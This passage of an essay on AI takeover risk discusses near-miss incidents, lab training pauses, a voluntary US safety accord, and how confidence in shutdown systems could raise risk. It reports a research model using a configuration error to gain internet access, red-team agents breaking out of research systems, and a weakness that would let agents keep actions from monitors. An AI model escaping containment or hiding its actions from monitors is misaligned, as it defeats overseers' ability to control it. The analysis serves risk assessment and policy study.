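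Safety work can also prevent accidents that would have warned people. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want people to make better use of the accidents that do occur, not to let accidents happen, since preventing one also prevents the harm it would do. They think a near miss might be enough to persuade people, with much less harm than an accident.

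### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was close to a near miss of this kind, because it did little damage but revealed a lot. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its powerful models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitored its agents more closely. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile, reports that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI's willingness to use that much computing power on monitoring suggests that it learned something from the attack.

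But the new precautions soon failed. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused training during the year, and OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

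Before OpenAI resumed training on October 1, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. It is encouraging that the company looked for weaknesses instead of waiting for another accident.

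The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on October 22, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research described several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

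The US government did much less. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

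The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House chose this light approach, which Trump called "self-policing", despite growing calls for regulation. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. In October he set up a task force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. None of this slowed AI development, and the kill-switch bill had already stalled in the House.

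In early December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the later date. More than two months after the signing, the accord therefore still consisted mostly of promises.

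In 2026, companies treated each failure as a fault to repair before carrying on, which looks much like what Cappelen and colleagues feared. That may have been proportionate, since the incidents did little harm and a long halt would have been expensive. A trillion-dollar disaster would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. But the 2026 response is poor evidence that people would act firmly on early warnings, when action is easiest.

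The prospect of resistance also affects Carlsmith's premises unequally. Better isolation and monitoring make it harder for an ordinary failure to become a very costly one, which is a reason to lower the probability of premise 4 a little. They are a weaker reason to lower premise 5, which concerns AI systems that have already done enormous damage. Still, moderate reductions in both, from 65% to 45% for premise 4 and from 40% to 30% for premise 5, would cut Carlsmith's original total to 2.7%, almost as large a cut as halving premise 5 alone.

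### Could confidence in shutdown increase the risk?

People who expect to be able to stop a misaligned AI may take less care to avoid building one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI will try to take over and a 60% chance that it would succeed, so the risk of a takeover is 6%. A new shutdown system cuts the chance of success to 40%. If this reassures developers so much that they test their models less carefully before release, and the chance of an attempt doubles to 20%, the risk rises to 8%, even though the shutdown system works as well as they think. If the system turns out to be useless, the risk is 12%.

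In general, let *a* be the chance of an attempt and *s* the chance that it succeeds, and let *a*′ and *s*′ be the same chances after people have improved their defences and adjusted their behaviour. The risk rises if

*a*′ × *s*′ > *a* × *s*.

In the example, the shutdown system reduces the risk as long as the chance of an attempt stays below 15%.

Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to make this kind of trade. They argue that developers with a perfectly safe system will be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power. OpenAI's October decision shows how better defences can lead to more development. The Tribune lists improvements to OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown systems among the steps the company took before resuming training. A company that has made its systems safer has a better case for using them, so this isn't necessarily reckless, but the company needs to be right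 about how much safer they are.

It is hard to tell how much false confidence changes what developers do. Companies already have strong reasons to hurry, such as profit and fear of their rivals, and might take the same risks even if they didn't believe an off switch would work. Believing that resistance is hopeless can also be harmful, because it gives people little reason to prepare. Developers would be sensible to decide how well a model must do in safety tests before they consider how easily they could shut it down. A better off switch would then add protection without becoming an excuse to release a more dangerous model.
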